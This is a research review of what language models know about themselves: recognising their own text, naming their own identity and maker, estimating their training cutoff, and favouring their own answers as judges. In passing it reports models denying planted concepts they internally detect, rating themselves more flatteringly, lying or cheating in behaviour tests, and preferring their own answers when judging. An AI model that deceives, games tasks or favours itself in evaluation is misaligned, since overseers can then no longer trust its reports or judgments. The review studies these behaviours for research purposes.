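To test whether the self-index causes the answer, the researchers edited six of the seven successful models. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which an Assistant message differed most from the same text in a user message. They then replaced the Assistant message's values along those directions with the user message's values. The rate of "you" answers fell to 0.07 or less in every model. The reverse edit made every model claim to have written user messages more often, though the effect was small in some. After the edits, the models could still report the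 last number in the message and multiply two numbers.

The same edits changed behavior in a game that never mentions authorship. One player, the setter, thinks of a secret number, and the other guesses it. A message announces that its writer is the setter, so the model must work out who wrote it to know which role to play. In the models that could play the game properly, removing the self-index tended to turn setters into guessers, and installing it tended to turn guessers into setters.

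In Li and colleagues' test, a model was scored as correct for answering "you" even though it had written none of the messages, so it was only reporting the label. A prefill also carries the Assistant's label, but the correct answer is that someone else wrote it. A model that relied entirely on labels could therefore score perfectly in Li and colleagues' test and fail to recognize any prefill.

Formatting also affects the model's answer. When Qwen3.8-27B answered without reasoning, removing the empty reasoning block from the Assistant's messages lowered its probability of "you" for those messages from 0.79 to 0.10. When it could reason first, it still answered "you" 63% of the time.

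### Recognition that does not reach the answer

The six models that had a self-index but did not use it fit a wider pattern, in which a model's activity contains information that its answers do not reflect. Ardoin and colleagues found such information in almost every layer after the first, any of which they could use to separate a model's summaries from human ones.

Zhou and colleagues tried to turn such information into correct answers. Without help, the three models they tested, each with about 8 billion weights, averaged below 50% correct on single texts. The researchers attribute the low scores to the last step of the computation, in which the model converts its activity into probabilities for the next token. They found that differences between authors shrank sharply at that step when the model was answering a question about authorship.

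A program predicted the author of each text from the model's internal activity, then pushed the model's answer to match. Average accuracy rose from 39% to 83% for Qwen3-8B, from 49% to 66% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 49% to 88% for a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B.

The added program makes the decision and the push makes the model repeat it, though Zhou and colleagues describe this as awakening an awareness that the model already had. The scores measure how well a program can read the model's activity, and they would be just as high if the model had no tendency to recognize its own text. The explanation about lost information is also incomplete, because a yes-or-no answer needs very little information and the program's verdict is just as short. The model more likely has the information but has not learned to connect it to the question.

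An improvement from better prompting would be more convincing evidence, because the model itself would then make the connection. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found such an improvement in a related task. They added the activity for a concept to a Qwen model with 32 billion weights while it read the earlier part of a conversation, then asked whether anyone had done so. The model normally denied it, although its middle layers contained clear signs of detection that weakened in the final layers. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by 0.6%. The task concerned planted concepts, so it doesn't show that the same prompt would help a model recognize its own writing. The gain that Wang and colleagues got from better questions is more relevant to self-recognition.

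### How the accounts fit together

The accounts differ mainly in the evidence they assume the model uses, and each works only where that evidence is available.

| Account | Evidence it relies on | What it explains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship direction | Resemblance to an assistant's style | Why changing one direction changes the claim, for single texts and pairs | How a model could tell its text from another assistant's |
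| Test against the Assistant | How predictable the text is to two personas | Why a pirate claims a dragon's text | How the Assistant judges its own text |
| Comparison with earlier activity | What the model stored before it replied | Why a model disowns a forced word or topic | Text from another conversation, for which nothing is stored |
| Self-index | The label on a message | How some models attribute earlier messages | Prefills, which have the same label |

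Some of these could be parts of one process. The authorship direction might represent the final decision regardless of the evidence used, so that a match with an earlier plan and a familiar style would both activate it. Results so far suggest some separation, since the layer that mattered most for disowning a forced word in Opus 4.1 was slightly past the middle, while the best layer for reporting planted concepts was about two-thirds of the way through. But the researchers studied different models with different tasks, and none measured the authorship direction while a model was judging a prefill. Measuring it in one model, then removing it to see whether the model's answer changed, would show whether the two judgments share a final step.

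## Does a model know its own name and maker?

Most current models usually give the right name and maker, but they often can't state their exact version without help. *Who do LLMs self identify as* reports a 2026 test that asked 190 models short questions such as "Who are you?" The median model gave a wrong name in under 1% of its answers, although about 60% of the models gave one at least once. A correct answer depends mainly on whether someone supplied the name in the context or during training.

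### Where the name can come from

The most direct source of a model's name and maker is a system prompt, a set of instructions that a company or developer places in the context before the user's first message. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) got three chat products to repeat the opening lines of their system prompts, and all three named the model. ChatGPT's began, "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI." A model with this line in its context only has to read it to identify itself. It will usually accept a false name too. In *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself Kimi in all ten trials when the system prompt said it was Kimi.

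The April 2026 system prompt for Anthropic's Claude apps identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.7, according to Anthropic's *System Prompts* page. The apps' system prompts don't apply to the API, which programmers use to send requests to a model. When the programmer Simon Willison asked Claude 4 Opus through the API what model it was, it answered that it was Claude, created by Anthropic, but gave no version. The name and maker must have come from its weights. The missing version is weaker evidence of what the model knows, because it may have just given a short answer.

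A developer can put a name into a model's weights during post-training by including dialogues in which the Assistant states it. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, had once appeared to say that OpenAI developed it. When Li and colleagues tested it for their 2024 study *I'm Spartacus*, it gave the same short answer to every question about its identity, naming Spark and iFlytek. Training on such dialogues may also explain why models identify their family more reliably than their version, because a company can reuse the dialogues from one release to the next and may not have chosen the final name when it trains the model.

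If neither source supplies a name, the model has to infer one from cues such as the language of the question, its wording, and the fact that an AI assistant is answering. Pretraining data shapes these guesses, but it contains plenty of text about older models and little about the model itself, because most of that text appears after training ends. Even if the data mentioned the new model, the model would still have to recognize that the description applied to itself.

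The name a model is most likely to guess for itself has changed over time. According to *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, almost every early chat model called itself ChatGPT because its training data contained no other example of a modern AI assistant. A commenter adds that some models trained on pre-2022 text call themselves Siri or Alexa. Newer training data describe many assistants, so the guess depends more on context. For example, an AI that writes in Chinese is more likely to be DeepSeek.

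### The 2024 study of identity confusion

Li and colleagues tested 27 models with 77 questions collected online and expanded with a language model. They questioned models from English-speaking countries in Chinese, and Chinese models in English. Seven of the 27 (25.93%) showed what the researchers call identity confusion, though elsewhere the paper gives the number as six.

The researchers counted six kinds of confusion, including false claims about a model's abilities and links to another company's service, so a model could be among the seven without claiming to be another model. About 63% of the cases they found concerned who had created the model, and almost none were direct claims to be a different model. They stopped questioning a model after its first confused answer, so the study can't show how often any model was wrong.

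A model that names a competitor might be a relabeled copy of that competitor's model. To check, Li and colleagues gave the same questions to each confused model and the model it had named. They measured how often each used nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, then calculated the distance between the two sets of frequencies:

d = √Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)²

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the two models' frequencies for part of speech i. Two versions of GPT-2 were only 0.9 apart, while the confused models were much further from the models they had named. The researchers concluded that the confused models were not copies and that their wrong answers were hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact.

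One weakness of the measure is that some unrelated models, such as DeepSeek and Yi-34B, looked similar on one set of questions and different on others. A large distance is reasonable evidence that a model isn't a relabeled copy of another. But its developer may still have trained it on some of the other model's answers, since it could learn a name from them without learning the same grammar. Contaminated training data, which iFlytek blamed for Spark's answers, could include such text.

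A model's mistakes about its own name matter commercially, whatever their cause. In a survey of 208 users by the same researchers, willingness to use a model fell by 36% when it claimed to be a different model, compared with 14% when it got wrong which of two decimals is larger. About 30% of respondents thought a model that misidentified itself might have plagiarized another.

### The right family but not the version

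Lehr and colleagues found that GPT-4o strongly preferred its own name to its rivals' names in the ChatGPT web interface, but not through the API. They suspected that the API version could not identify itself, so they asked models which AI model they were and, in separate questions, which version of Claude, Gemini and GPT they were. They asked each question 20 times through the API with no system prompt.

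Four of the models were reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. They named the right family in 314 of 320 trials, answered wrongly in four and refused to answer in two. All four wrong answers came from the OpenAI models. None of these models ever gave its exact model name.

Two older models without this reasoning did much worse. GPT-4o had corrected every wrong suggestion in the web interface, but through the API it nearly always agreed that it was Claude and usually said it was "based on Claude 2.0". Gemini 2.0 Flash typically agreed that it was Claude too, and added that Anthropic had trained it. But when the researchers asked which version of Gemini it was, it usually said only that Google had trained it. These models evidently had some knowledge of their maker, but a leading question could override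 it.

Lehr and colleagues note that the reasoning models seemed better at inferring their identity. These models also differed in their post-training, which may have included more examples that state the model's name, so reasoning may not be the cause. Running one model with and without reasoning would separate the two explanations.

The Situational Awareness Dataset by Laine and colleagues tests self-knowledge more broadly. Some of its questions are about the model itself, such as who made it. Other items are instructions that a model can follow correctly only if it knows what it is. All 16 models tested in 2024 beat chance overall, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far below the human baseline on some tasks. Chat models did better than their base versions on the dataset but not on tests of general knowledge. This supports the view that models learn facts about themselves mainly in post-training.

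### What current models say without a system prompt

Companies that host models sometimes add a system prompt without telling the user, which can make it hard to test a model without one. *Some models don't identify with their official name* excluded 25 models for this reason. Of the remaining 102, 38 named a different model at least once, although the post's introduction gives the number as 36. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so most often, 77% of the time, followed by Kimi K2.5 at 39%.

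The later, more thorough test of 190 models used eight questions in eight languages, each sampled five times, for 320 answers per model. The finding that 60% of models gave a wrong name at least once depends heavily on this number. A model that gives a wrong name once in 300 answers on average would have about a two-in-three chance of doing so at least once in 320. Across all models, about 8% of answers contained a wrong name, far above the median model's rate, so a minority of models produced most of the errors.

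Accuracy varied widely by language and was highest in English and lowest in Japanese. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models often did so in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese. This may be because developers write most of their identity examples in one or two languages, so models guess more in the others. The table gives some of the wrong answers quoted in *Who do LLMs self identify as*.

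| Maker of the model | Language of the question | What the model called itself |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chinese | Alibaba's Qwen |
| OpenAI | French | Google Assistant |
| Google | Japanese | OpenAI's GPT-4o |
| DeepSeek | Russian | ChatGPT |
| Moonshot | English | Claude |
| Mistral | Japanese | Bing |

Indirect questions produce more errors. In *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026), an AI agent questioned 16 models indirectly about their origins, with up to three follow-up questions. The models usually had a generic system prompt that didn't name them. Depending on the model, between 0% and 82% of conversations contained a direct false claim, most often that the model came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. MiniMax-M2.5 had the highest rate, while GPT-5.4 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B were close to zero.

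These rates overstate how often an ordinary user would get a wrong name, since some of the questions invited role-play or guesses. Another language model judged the answers, and Krishna and Jain checked a sample and found that it did not consistently separate direct claims from hedged ones. But the differences between versions are too large to dismiss. The rate fell from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for Kimi K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Developers can apparently fix most of the problem within one release.

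### Is a wrong name evidence of distillation?

When a model calls itself Claude, many people conclude that its developer trained it on Claude's outputs. The argument is strongest when the model keeps giving the same wrong name. When Kimi K2 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude about 95% to 100% of the time. Perceptron Mk1 gave wrong names in 88% of its answers, but they were spread over more than a dozen identities, which looks like guessing.

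A model that gives another model's name as its own wasn't necessarily distilled from that model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked in Chinese, called itself ChatGPT in one answer and said DeepSeek had developed it in another, but few people would infer that Anthropic distilled both. A wrong name might come from careless data cleaning or ordinary web text. A model that gives its correct name could still have been distilled from Claude, because its developer could automatically replace the name in the training data, as a commenter on *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* points out.

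This evidence can disappear quickly. On July 17, 2026, with an empty system prompt, Kimi K3 called itself Claude in four of ten trials. With so few trials, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 17% to 69%. By July 20 it was calling itself Kimi every time, and the researchers suspect that Moonshot had changed something on its servers. The evidence from writing style is mixed. Desai and colleagues found that Kimi K3's prose is close to Claude's. But *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* found that, in tests that tempted models to lie, Kimi K3 used Claude's typical phrases about being honest in 11% of its answers, compared with 88% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its punctuation was also more like GPT-5.2's.

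The post also describes a study by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who found that most of Kimi K3's claims to be Claude came from one wording of the question. When he prefilled the start of its answer, the model completed it with dated identifiers for particular Claude releases, such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101. Claude models never use these identifiers when they describe themselves, so Kimi K3 must have learned them elsewhere, perhaps from code or records of API requests.

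### One question, several possible answers

Suppose an invented company, Northlake, releases a model named Heron 4. A tester asks it "What is your name?" with no system prompt. The table shows how the model would answer based on each source of knowledge.

| Source | Likely answer | Pattern over many trials |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | None in this case; otherwise "Heron 4" | Changes when the prompt changes |
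| Northlake's post-training examples | "Heron, made by Northlake" | Steady and correct |
| Another model's replies in the training data, with the name left in | "Claude, made by Anthropic" | Steady but wrong |
| Guess based on pretraining | "ChatGPT", or perhaps "DeepSeek" in Chinese | Varies with language and wording |
| Guess based on the question | "Claude 2", if the tester asks which version of Claude it is | Follows the tester's suggestion |

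Several of these can push one model toward different answers. The training examples might make "Heron" almost certain in English but only slightly more likely than "ChatGPT" in Japanese, so a single answer is weak evidence of what produced it.

The tester should first check for a hidden system prompt. *Who do LLMs self identify as* did this by sending very short messages such as "hi" and looking at how many tokens the host counted. A count above about ten suggests that the host added text.

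The next step is to confirm that the host is running Heron 4, without relying on what the model says. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies a model by comparing its one-word answers with stored profiles of 94 models. With 31 questions, each asked four times, the method identified all 14 models in one test when they had no system prompt. Its accuracy was still between 91% and 94% when the models had a generic prompt or an invented persona. The method can therefore identify a model even when it gives a false name.

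The tester can then ask Heron 4 for its name many times, in different wordings and languages, and follow up with leading questions. "Are you Claude?" tests whether it accepts a real competitor's name. "Are you Solace?", which uses one of the invented names from the 190-model test, tests whether it tends to agree with any suggestion. If it accepts "Claude" but rejects "Solace", it has some tendency to identify as Claude in particular. If it accepts both, its agreement can't be used as evidence.

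A consistent answer suggests recall but doesn't prove it, because a model could make the same guess every time, especially if one assistant dominates its training data. If a model correctly answers "Heron, made by Northlake" and neither name appeared on the web before training ended, it could hardly have guessed them, so it must have learned them from Northlake's examples. The answer "Claude" is harder to interpret because a new Claude model could infer the name from text about older ones.

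The training data is the best evidence of why a model keeps giving the same wrong name. The OLMo chat models consistently call themselves ChatGPT when they give a wrong name, and Ai2 publishes the data it trains them on. Researchers could count the examples in which an assistant says it is ChatGPT, remove them, retrain the model and see whether it still gives that name.

A model's written reasoning can also give a clue to how it arrives at an identity. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale wrote "As ChatGPT, I should respond" before it had given any name, so it seems to have started from that identity instead of weighing alternatives. Kimi K2.5 was more cautious when told that it wasn't Claude. In one reply, it said it would have to take the correction seriously because it couldn't inspect its own code or weights.

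### Knowing a name is not knowing how one behaves

A developer can teach a model its name with a few examples, but the model may know little else about itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models can predict their own behavior. The study used nine models from six companies and ran three of the models both with and without reasoning. It used nine existing tests of behaviors such as lying under pressure and cheating on tasks.

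In one test, a model gives a correct answer and a user objects. The researchers measured how often the model abandoned its answer in each school subject, then asked it to predict those rates. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the predictions carry no information. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly predicted that it would never give in on any subject, so its predictions couldn't distinguish one subject from another.

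| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's prediction about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same model's prediction about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
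| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

Asking a model about AI agents in general predicted its behavior as well as asking it about itself. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave but little knowledge of their own peculiarities. The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. For harmful behaviors, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

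A low correlation means less when all models behave alike, because there is little to know about any one model. On the test of general ability, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model. On some tests of agents that must follow a company's rules, the figure was about 97%, yet the models still predicted themselves poorly. The agent results are harder to interpret because the models saw only the start of a long task. The newest models in the study, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were better at predicting how AI assistants behave in general but no better at identifying their own tendencies.

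Training can teach a model its name, but it works less well for teaching a model about its own behavior. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behavior, the models got better at predicting the behaviors in those records but improved little on others. The training also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described their behavior before training.

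## Can a model work out when its training data end?

A model can usually name a date when asked for its knowledge cutoff. Many of the models tested in 2025 named one that was too early, in some cases by two years. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later reported that GPT-5 came closer, giving October 2024, one month after the date OpenAI declares. But even a correct answer doesn't show that the model worked the date out, because its developer may have put the date into its training examples.

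### Three dates for one model

The cutoff the maker declares, the one the model states and the one researchers measure can all differ for the same model.

Even the declared date can mean more than one thing. Anthropic publishes a "training data cutoff" and a "reliable knowledge cutoff" for its models. For Claude Fable 5, both are January 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a training data cutoff of July 2025, but the reliable knowledge cutoff is February 2025. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) measured the end of Haiku 4.5's knowledge at October 2024, earlier than both dates.

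A model may also know about events after its declared cutoff date. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that this date may cover only the pre-training data. Examples that the developer collects afterwards for post-training can reveal a little about later events.

### Finding where the knowledge stops

Pęzik and colleagues built LLMLagBench's 1,713 news questions from about 80,000 news items published from 2021 to 2025. A DeepSeek model drafted about 8,400 questions, and the researchers hand-picked those whose answers were hard to predict in advance, about seven for each week of news. A typical question is who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024.

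Each model answers briefly or replies "I don't know". The DeepSeek model scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 by comparing it with the correct one. Its scores agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 500 questions.

The researchers put the scores in order of event date and run an algorithm called PELT, which looks for sudden changes in the average. It divides the sequence into segments so as to make a total as small as possible. With a common choice of cost, the total is:

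Σ (score − average of its segment)² + λ · (number of breaks)

The penalty λ stops the algorithm from adding a break for every small fluctuation. Suppose the scores are 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0 and λ is 2. Without a break, the average is 1 and the squared distances from it add up to 6. A break in the middle gives averages of 1.75 and 0.25, and the squared distances add up to 1.5. Adding the penalty brings the total to 3.5, which is still less than 6, so the algorithm adds the break. A second break could reduce the total by at most 1.5, which is less than its penalty, so the algorithm stops at one.

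The table compares the three dates for seven models, as they stood in 2025. If a model's scores dropped more than once, the measured date is that of the last drop, except for Grok-4, whose drops came in November 2024 and January 2025.

| Model | Stated | Measured | Declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | September 2021 | September 2023 | July 2024 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | September 2022 | March 2024 | April 2024 |
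| Grok-4 | November 2023 | late 2024 | November 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | April 2024 | December 2024 | January 2025 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | September 2023 | December 2023 |
| Kimi K2 | April 2025 | January 2025 | July 2025 |

Of the 35 models in the study, 34 had a measurable drop. At least 20 gave a date earlier than their last drop, and nine gave a later one.

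The measured date can be wrong too. A model that refuses to answer gets the same low score as one that doesn't know, and some models learn in post-training to refuse questions about anything after a certain date. Pęzik and colleagues therefore count refusals separately. Grok-4's refusal rate rose from 6.5% to 77% at its cutoff, which the researchers take as a sign that its refusals begin about where its data end. But we can't tell from the count what a model would have said if it had answered.

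GPT-4o may have learned about events after its declared cutoff of October 2023 that it does not report by default. When Paleka and colleagues asked it when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that it knew of no such meeting. When a system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it described their meeting of November 15. This could have been a guess, since the press had already discussed a possible visit in October.

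Some drops in score may have nothing to do with where the training data end. Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, then to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such early drops mark separate phases of training. However, at least 13 of the 35 models, from nine companies, had a drop in February 2023, and it seems unlikely that all nine companies changed their data at that point. Perhaps the questions became harder, or the web text that all the companies use changed.

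### Newer models and other kinds of knowledge

In July 2026, Jia measured the cutoffs of newer models using economic history instead of news. Jia gave each model only a date and asked it to recall what the market did next. Jia repeated the question 20 times for most models and set the cutoff at the last month for which the model offered a remembered outcome more than 10% of the time. Three small models offered outcomes for every period but were right only about half the time, so Jia treated their answers as guesses and did not assign those models a cutoff.

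Seven of the remaining models had an official date. The Claude dates below are the reliable ones.

| Model | Measured | Declared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | June 2025 | December 2025 | 6 months early |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | October 2025 | January 2026 | 3 months early |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2024 | February 2025 | 4 months early |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | May 2024 | January 2025 | 8 months early |
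| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2024 | January 2025 | 7 months early |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | none |
| GPT-5.4-mini | September 2025 | August 2025 | 1 month late |

LLMLagBench had also put the end of Gemini 2.5 Flash's knowledge at June 2024, which makes that date more credible. The exact month still depends on the settings. Changing the 10% threshold moved most cutoffs by no more than a month, but changing the sampling temperature moved one by four months. Jia did not report the models' own answers about their cutoffs, so these results can't show whether newer models name theirs more accurately. The newest models have later cutoffs; Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5.

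Qian and colleagues compared the date when a model's knowledge ends with its stated and declared dates, using 2,226 facts about US inflation, interest rates, share prices and similar figures. For most facts, the model had to choose among four values. They excluded from the accuracy score any figure that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. GPT-5's knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024, matching both its stated and declared dates to within about a month. DeepSeek-V3.2, which has no declared date, gave July 2024 as its cutoff, and its knowledge also extended into that quarter.

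The result for Llama 3.3 70B was very different, and no single date describes both its news and its financial knowledge. It did well on questions about news up to February 2023, and its scores last dropped for news from that September, but its accuracy was at chance for financial figures after mid-2021. Many news sites report a celebrity's death, while an exact share price may appear on only a few pages, so a model could stop learning one kind of fact well before the other.

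When asked directly for its training cutoff, Llama 3.3 gave December 2023, the date Meta declares. GPT-4o also gave its declared date, although its financial knowledge ended about six months earlier. If these models had inferred their cutoffs from their financial knowledge, they should have given earlier dates. They more likely repeated a date supplied in training or in the context.

### Why knowledge fades before the declared date

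People keep writing about a month long after it ends, so a copy of the web from June contains years of commentary on old events but only a few weeks of text about May. The training data therefore cover their last months thinly, and a model may have too few examples from them to learn from. This is also why a model knows so little about its own release. Jia's finding that five of seven cutoffs came early fits this explanation but doesn't rule out others, such as a developer using less recent data.

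In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) found another reason by examining publicly available training data. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 frequently edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on every version. They call the month with the lowest average perplexity, when Wikipedia's text best fits the model, the effective cutoff.

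For the RedPajama model, that month was in mid-2019, even though its developers had included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. More than 80% of the Wikipedia articles in its training data were versions from before 2023. New crawls of the web pick up many old pages, including outdated copies of Wikipedia on other sites. Developers run programs to delete duplicates, but the programs miss copies that differ only in details such as spacing or citation numbers, so the old versions outnumber the new one.

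A comparison of two versions of the Pythia model supports this. The developers deliberately included a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times in the standard version's training data, and that version fit that month best by a clear margin. The other version was trained on the same data with duplicates removed, and its best fit was earlier and less distinct.

Cheng and colleagues measured which period's text a model fits best, which isn't necessarily the period of its latest training data. RedPajama could have learned some facts from 2023 and still fit the Wikipedia of 2019 best. But the distinction hardly matters to a user who wants current tax rules if the model mostly learned the old ones.

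### Why the stated date can be earlier still

Grok-4 gave a training cutoff that was a year too early. Sparse training data about that final year can't explain the error, because the model's average score stayed at 1.67 out of 2 until November 2024. GPT-OSS-120B gave a cutoff two years before its knowledge faded.

These models may instead have repeated the cutoffs of older ones. The web contains many conversations in which ChatGPT gives its cutoff, and some developers train on other models' outputs. Pęzik and colleagues' data fit this idea. GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B and OpenChat 3.5 all gave September 2021, the declared cutoff of GPT-3.5, as their own. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave two dates, one of which was also September 2021, though its data ran to 2024.

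A second date recurs in the same way. GPT-4o's declared cutoff is October 2023, and Grok-3, Amazon's Nova Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 all gave that month as their own, although all three had knowledge from well into 2024. Companies collecting data at similar times would not explain why their models had this later knowledge. The paper's table also lists October 2023 for Grok-4, but the text gives November.

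The pattern is suggestive, but proof would require changing the training data and seeing whether the stated date changes. Researchers have done this for the closely related question of which year a model treats as the current one.

### The year in a model's grammar and the year it states

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, found that base models reveal a year through verb tense. The Stanford researchers gave models the words "In 1960 there", "In 2024 there" and so on, and compared the probabilities of the next word. "Was" and "were" treat the year as past, while "is", "are" and "will" treat it as present or future. The implied current year is the first year y for which

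p(past | y) < p(present or future | y)

Suppose a model gives the past forms 70% and the other forms 25% after "In 2022 there", 60% and 35% after "In 2023 there", and 40% and 55% after "In 2024 there". Its implied year is 2024.

Across 13 base models, the implied year differed from the year the training data end by 0.85 years on average. It was right for four models, too early for eight and too late for one. Thin coverage of recent months would produce this lean toward early dates. When the prompt also included a month, the average error fell to 0.75 years, but OLMo2-7B was off by five years.

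The perplexity method from *Dated Data* was off by 2.71 years on the same models. That comparison is a little unfair, because the method estimates which period a model fits best, not when its data end.

The implied year seems to come directly from the training text. OLMo2-1B, an earlier relative of OLMo-3, went through two stages of pre-training on different data. Its implied year was 2021 after the first stage and 2023 after the second. The researchers also counted how often each year appeared in a sentence with each tense, without using a language model, and the year implied by those counts moved from 2017 to 2023.

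The year a model states when asked has a different origin. Before post-training, OLMo2-1B's answers to ten prompts about the current year averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues, it said 2023 every time. To find out why, van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with altered dialogues:

- When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, and with it nearly every year, the model consistently said 2021.
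- When they shifted all the years by a fixed amount, the stated year shifted with them. It matched the target exactly for seven of eight targets, which ranged from 1988 to 2223, and missed the other by one year.

Learning to follow instructions therefore makes the model's answer consistent, and the years in the dialogues determine which answer it gives. This is good evidence that old dates in post-training data can make a model state an old date. But the researchers did not test stated cutoffs, so the evidence supports the explanation for Grok-4 and GPT-OSS only indirectly.

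Developers can also put the date in a system prompt, but this changes the year a model states much more than the tenses it uses. The main test used a version of OLMo2-1B trained on examples with the year in the system prompt. Researchers gave it each year from 1900 to 2250 in turn as the current year. The year it stated matched the one it was given in 94.6% of the 351 cases. The year implied by its tenses matched in only 1.7% and always fell between 2019 and 2030.

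This gap varies a lot between models. Qwen3.5-27B adopted the stated year every time and the implied year 53.3% of the time. Gemma3-4B adopted the implied year more often (39.9%) than the stated one (23.1%). But most of the models, including several that always adopted the stated year, usually did not adopt the implied one.

Editing the weights gave a similar split. One kind of edit could change the stated year and another the implied year, but neither changed both. The researchers also traced both years through OLMo2-7B's layers. The choice of tense depended on the model's activity at the year itself, and swapping in the activity from another year could change the tense. For the stated year, they found no location that mattered consistently across different wordings. A chat model's choice of tense may therefore reflect a good estimate of its cutoff that the model doesn't use to answer a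 question about the date.

A test by Qian and colleagues also showed that what a model says about time can differ from what it knows. They asked GPT-5 to predict economic figures, first without a date and then after an instruction such as "Assume that today is May 31, 2023." The instruction cut the share of answers in which GPT-5 claimed to already know the outcome from 39% to 1%, but accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. GPT-5 was still using its knowledge of later events but now labeled its answers as predictions.

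### Correcting for thin recent knowledge

A model could in principle allow for the thin coverage of recent months. Suppose the training data of Heron 4, the invented model from the naming example, end in June 2026. Suppose also that when a month ends, the web contains 10% of the text it will ever have about that month, and that this share rises to 25% after one month, 40% after two, 55% after three and nearly 100% after a year.

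| Month of the events | Share of the eventual text in Heron 4's data |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | nearly 100% |
| March 2026 | 55% |
| April 2026 | 40% |
| May 2026 | 25% |
| June 2026 | 10% |

If Heron 4 picks the last month it knows at least half as well as usual, it will say its training data end in March 2026, which is three months too early. But if it also knows how text accumulates, it can infer that March, with 55% coverage, is about three months before the end of the data, which points to June. May, with 25% coverage, should be one month before the end, which also points to June.

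To estimate today's date, a model would also need to estimate how much time has passed since its training data ended. Claude Fable 5's data end in January 2026, but Anthropic released it on June 9 and plans to keep it available until at least June 2027. A model in that position should assume that several months have passed, and perhaps more than a year.

A model can't count the documents it learned from, so it has to judge how well it knows each month, and such judgments can be poor. Qian and colleagues asked GPT-5 to choose a value and say whether it knew the answer. Within the period its knowledge covered, it said it did not know 46% of the facts used to score accuracy. In a separate test that didn't ask whether it knew the answer, it got 75% of those same facts right. The questions were multiple-choice, so it might have recognized figures it could not have recalled unaided. Still, a model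 that underrates its knowledge could place its cutoff too early.

GPT-5's claims about what it knew gave useful information about when its training data ended. It denied knowing any of the 231 scored facts from after its measured cutoff, and its claims of knowledge declined in the same quarter as its accuracy. Llama 3.3's claims would have been less useful, because it kept claiming knowledge for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance.

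None of these studies shows a model reaching a better date through the steps in the Heron example. GPT-5's nearly correct answer could come from such reasoning, but it could equally be a date that OpenAI taught it. To separate these possibilities, researchers could repeat an open model's post-training with all mentions of cutoffs removed from the data. They could then ask the model for its cutoff before and after explaining that training data contain relatively little text about the most recent months, and check whether the second answer is more accurate.

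## Do models acting as judges favor their own answers?

Many models favor their own answers when judging, but by much less than simple tests suggest, and some favor other models' answers instead. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested 16 models as judges in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026). On tasks other than news summaries, a judge was on average about five percentage points more likely to vote for its own worse answer than for another model's worse answer to the same question. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more biased. In September 2026, researchers reported that each of their eight judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, ranked its own medical answers higher than the other judges ranked them.

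### Why a judge's votes for itself are not enough

A judge that picks its own answer may be right. If one model writes better answers than another, a fair judge should usually prefer them, even if it wrote them itself.

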